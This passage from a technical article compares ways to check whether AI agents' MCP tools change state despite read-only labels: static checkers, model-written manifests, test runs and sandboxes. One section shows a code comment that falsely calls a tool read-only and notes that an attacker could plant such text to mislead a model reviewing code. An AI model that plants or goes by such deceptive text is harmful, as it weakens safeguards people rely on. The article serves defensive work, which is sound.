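DCIChecker's reported precision is 96% and its recall 97%, based on 400 hand-checked results. It had flagged half of the tools in that sample, but only 11% of all tools. Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample had a mismatch. At that rate, DCIChecker missed about 380 mismatches in the full set and found about 1,830, which puts its recall nearer 83%. Because this estimate rests on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 93%.

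That is still far better than security scanners do on this task. The researchers wrote 40 test tools that each make an undisclosed change to persistent state. DCIChecker detected 39 of them, Snyk's Agent Scan 12, Bandit 8 and Semgrep 1. An undisclosed write isn't necessarily a vulnerability, so there was no particular reason for the last three scanners to flag it.

DCIChecker also works from source code, so it misses many of the same things a static scanner does, such as a database trigger or a change on someone else's server. Its three-level limit probably misses little of a project's own code. In 9,975 tools whose call chains the researchers measured, 84.5% of the chains ended within two levels, and only 4.7% of the third-level calls led to more project code. But 43.3% of the third-level calls went to external libraries, whose source isn't in the bundle.

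A much weaker check tests only whether a declaration exists. Pull request 2486 for GitHub's own MCP server (GitHub, 2026) adds a test that parses the server's Go source and fails if any tool omits `ReadOnlyHint`. Go sets an omitted value to false, so without such a test nobody can tell whether a false value was deliberate or an oversight. The issue behind the proposal suggests requiring developers to choose a value when they register a tool. A later pull request moves the check into a package that GitHub's remote server can reuse.

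The test for missing labels is worth having, but it would pass a deletion tool marked read-only. A similar error occurred during work on the MCP server of Appwrite (2026), a platform for building apps. One of the server's tools declared `destructiveHint` false but could call methods that delete data. An automated code reviewer noticed the conflict.

### Having a language model read the code

A model can also work out a tool's effects from the source code without relying on the description. In *AgentBound*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) use models to write a manifest of the capabilities each server needs, such as reading files, writing files or connecting to the network. GPT-5 mini goes through the code and documentation five times, each time drafting a manifest with a reason for each capability. GPT-5 then merges the drafts and can look at the code again. The researchers did this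 twice for 296 popular servers, using a different vocabulary each time, and paid $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest.

They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers and got no reply to 74% of them. The reported accuracy of 80.9% corresponds to 17 acceptances among 21 final verdicts, which is a small sample. A developer who glances at a plausible list may also not notice what it omits.

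A more informative check compared the model's answers with manifests that two of the researchers wrote by hand for 48 servers. Each manifest covered 17 capabilities, which gave 816 yes-or-no decisions, and the model agreed with the researchers on 787 (96.5%). This figure overstates the model's skill, because most servers need few of the 17 capabilities and a blank manifest would probably have been right about 80% of the time.

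Of the 29 disagreements, 23 were capabilities that the model left out. Omissions are the dangerous kind of error for a read-only label, because a tool that changes state could be labelled read-only. Bühler and colleagues also report a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.96, but recall should be the lower figure if the model omitted more capabilities than it added. The figures may be averages over servers rather than totals.

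A manifest also covers a whole server. If a server has both `read_note` and `delete_note`, its manifest includes deleting files but doesn't show which tool does it. Permission to use the network also doesn't distinguish a tool that runs a search from one that places an order. To get read-only labels, someone would have to ask the same questions about each tool, and the accuracy of those answers could be quite different.

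A model's main advantage over a simple scanner is that it can follow code and interpret names, though neither helps with code the model doesn't have. On the shop server, it could open `accounts.py`, find the deletion and correct the label on `close_account`. It could also identify a POST to `/orders/search` as probably a search without a rule for that path. In the known-answer test by Yao and colleagues, models followed confirmation steps into helper functions.

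The answers also depend on how someone asks the question. DCIChecker's developers compared their two prompts on the 400 hand-checked tools, 197 of which had a mismatch:

| Question to the model | Mismatches found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Are the description and code consistent? | 93 | 4 |
| Are they inconsistent? | 197 | 53 |
| Both, with a third prompt to settle conflicts | 192 | 8 |

The model and the code were the same in every row, and the researchers had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. For a read-only label, it is safer to ask for anything that could change state than to ask whether the tool is read-only. The same reasoning applies to merging drafts. In AgentBound, merging mainly removed capabilities that seemed unnecessary, but for a read-only label, a write that appears in even one draft is worth checking.

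Text in the code can mislead a model as well:

```python
def refresh(order):
    # Read-only: recalculates the total and returns it.
    return ledger.sync(order)
```

Parsers ignore comments, but a comment that wrongly describes a tool as read-only can mislead a language model. The comment may predate a change to the code, such as when `ledger.sync` began saving its result, or an attacker may have written it to deceive the model. Comments are easy to remove before the model reads the code. Names are harder to handle because a function called `fetch_total` can also write, but removing names would discard useful evidence, such as the word "search" in `/orders/search`, which suggests that the call only reads.

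It also helps to require the model to cite a file and line number for every effect it reports. A short program can then confirm that the line exists and contains the call, so an invented write is easy to reject. No similar check exists for a write the model failed to mention.

### Running the tool and comparing state

A test run doesn't require reading the code. The tester sets up a copy of the tool's folder and database, records their contents, calls the tool and records them again. If something differs, and a control run without the call doesn't produce the same difference, the tool changed it.

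Running a tool can reveal changes that analysis of its Python code cannot. The script that `disk_report` runs deletes old exports, so an old export placed in a test folder will be gone after the run. Changes made by triggers, compiled libraries and functions looked up by name are also visible afterwards, whatever language the code is in. When Huang and colleagues ran nine vulnerable servers in a sandbox, they flagged all nine, including the seven JavaScript servers that their static analysis had missed. The result shows that the method doesn't depend on the language, but because the servers were deliberately unsafe, it doesn't show how often a run would catch an ordinary write.

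A run that changes nothing is much weaker evidence. Take this tool:

```python
@mcp.tool()
def get_draft(title: str) -> str:
    """Return one draft."""
    path = Path("drafts", f"{title}.txt")
    text = path.read_text()
    if time.time() - path.stat().st_mtime > 30 * 86400:
        path.unlink()
    return text
```

A tool that fetches drafts might delete a requested draft if nobody has edited it for 30 days. A tester who creates a draft and immediately requests it will see no change. Repeating the call helps only if the tester also varies the draft's age. A static scanner finds the `path.unlink()` call because it checks both branches of the code. If a tool writes on one call in 100, 50 random calls have about a 60% chance of showing no write, and it takes about 300 calls to reduce that chance to 5%.

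Automatically chosen arguments can make this worse. *MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that calls MCP tools and fills in the arguments from their schemas. It sets every true-or-false argument to true, so a tool with a `dry_run` option would never do its real work. The program also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest writing or deleting. Skipping them is sensible for finding leaks of data into the tools' output, which is the program's purpose, but a test for state changes would need to include them.

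The program's network results show how much a limited run can miss. In 19 of 33 repositories, at least one tool had a declared capability that could involve contacting outside services. The runs showed network activity in only five of those 19, and also in four repositories where the program had found no such declaration.

Inputs also have to be realistic, because a tool that rejects a malformed file never reaches the code that the tester wants to observe. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested servers for access to files outside their proper scope and confirmed 150 cases. In six of them, the attack worked only inside a validly formatted file, such as a Word document.

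The tester also has to look where the change happens. In one of their cases, a server wrote a marker file outside its storage folder and returned nothing that revealed it, so the write was visible only in the file system.

Changes on a remote service are harder to observe. When `search_orders` runs, local files stay the same whether or not the shop's server saves something. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a test environment that records the requests servers send to outside services. Such a log contains the final method, URL and body, which is useful for a helper like `call_api`, whose method is a variable. To see what the service did with the request, the tester also needs a test account there and a way to compare the account's contents before and after the tool runs.

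Many servers need work before they will run. Tan and colleagues tried 91 popular repositories and completed a basic scan of 35. Of the rest, 19 failed to build, 31 failed to start, and six failed or timed out during a call. The success rate was higher for dedicated MCP servers, at 28 of 42. The much larger study by Huang, Tang and colleagues, which only required a server to start, got 86.3% of Python servers and 72.7% of Node.js servers running, but only 23.5% of those in Go and 11.9% in Rust. Static analysis is therefore often the only way to check many servers quickly, and test runs make more sense for a few important tools.

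### Limiting the call with a sandbox

A sandbox restricts what a tool can do without having to predict what it will do, so a write that the scanner missed fails. AgentBound's sandbox runs each server in a container with access to only the folders, environment variables and network addresses that the server's manifest and the user allow. If the model leaves file writing out of the manifest, a tool that needs it won't work, which is annoying but safer than an unapproved deletion.

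In tests with malicious servers, AgentBound's sandbox stopped all nine attacks that relied on resources outside their permissions. It didn't stop an SQL injection, because the server needed its database connection for normal work. Using a sandbox to check a read-only label has the same limit. A container can mount the notes folder as read-only, but it can't distinguish a search from a deletion if both are requests to an address that the server is allowed to contact.

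A container around a whole server also applies the same limits to every call. Adam and colleagues instead put small sandboxes inside the tool's code, around each operation that has an effect. The host sends each call with its own limits, such as "write only in the workspace folder". A static analysis checks that no effect bypasses the sandboxes and that the tool's code can't alter the limits before the sandboxes apply them.

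They compared this with three other protections in three scenarios. Each scenario has an intended variant, which should go ahead, and a divergent one, which the protection should block:

| Scenario | Intended | Divergent |
|---|---|---|
| `.env` file | The agent saves an API key in the project folder and edits the user's `.bashrc` settings file | The agent guesses the wrong folder for the key |
| Sensitive code | A tool writes code to a file | The tool also sends usage data over the network while the user works on private code |
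| Git push | The agent publishes a project with a harmless settings file | The settings file contains a secret key |

The researchers recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed them under each protection, so that differences in the models' choices couldn't affect the comparison. These were the results, with the intended variant first in each cell:

| Protection | `.env` file | Sensitive code | Git push | Correct out of 6 |
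|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed | 3 |
| One sandbox with fixed rules | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / allowed | Allowed / allowed | 3 |
| Static analysis alone | Blocked / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | 5 |
| Static analysis with per-call sandboxes | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | Allowed / blocked | 6 |

Static analysis alone blocked every divergent variant. Its only error was rejecting the intended file writes. The source doesn't show which folder the model will choose, so the analysis had to assume an unsafe one. With per-call sandboxes, the host could allow the write and the sandbox could check the path when the call ran. In the git scenario, the sandbox could either cut off the network or hide the file containing the key and let the agent publish the rest.

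The fixed sandbox did no better than having no protection. Its rules blocked changes to `.bashrc` that the user wanted, and allowed the network access through which data leaked in the other two scenarios. Stricter network rules would have prevented the leaks but would also have blocked the intended push to GitHub.

The perfect score comes from one Rust server and six cases, so it mostly shows that the idea can work. The researchers also supplied the policies, including which data was sensitive and what the user intended, and a real host would often get those wrong. The tool's developer also has to add the sandboxes, and few existing servers will have them. A user who installs a stranger's server today can realistically only run it in a container.

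### An order of checks for one tool

Suppose a scanner labels the shop's `order_price` tool unknown because it couldn't identify the plugin named in `CONFIG["pricing"]`. The shop wants to know whether agents can call the tool without a prompt. It makes sense to start with the checks that take the least effort and stop as soon as one shows that the tool changes state.

1. **Supply what the scanner lacked.** The shop's configuration names `loyalty_pricing`, so the scanner can now read that module:

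   ```python
   def apply(order):
       if order["code"] is None:
           return order["total"]
       row = db.execute("SELECT redeem_code(?)", (order["id"],)).fetchone()
       return row[0]
   ```

The plugin calls `redeem_code`, a function stored in the database. The function's source isn't in the project, so the tool is still labeled unknown, but there is now much less left to check.

2. **Compare the description.** "Return an order's price after discounts" mentions no change. If it had mentioned redeeming codes, the shop could have labelled the tool state-changing and stopped here. Its silence isn't evidence of a read, so the label stays the same.

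3. **Ask a model for possible changes.** The model points to the `redeem_code` line and suggests that the function may mark a discount code as used. That is a guess from a name, but it indicates what to test.

4. **Run the tool on a copy of the database.** An order without a code leaves every table unchanged. An order with an unused code changes that code's `used` field from 0 to 1. This settles the label as state-changing, and the shop keeps the second order as a test case for later versions.

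5. **If no run shows a change, restrict the tool.** The shop could then connect `order_price` to a read-only copy of the database. Simply using a login without write permission might not be enough, because some databases let a stored function run with its owner's permissions. On a read-only copy the function can't mark a code as used, so the host can skip the prompt even though nobody has read the function's source.
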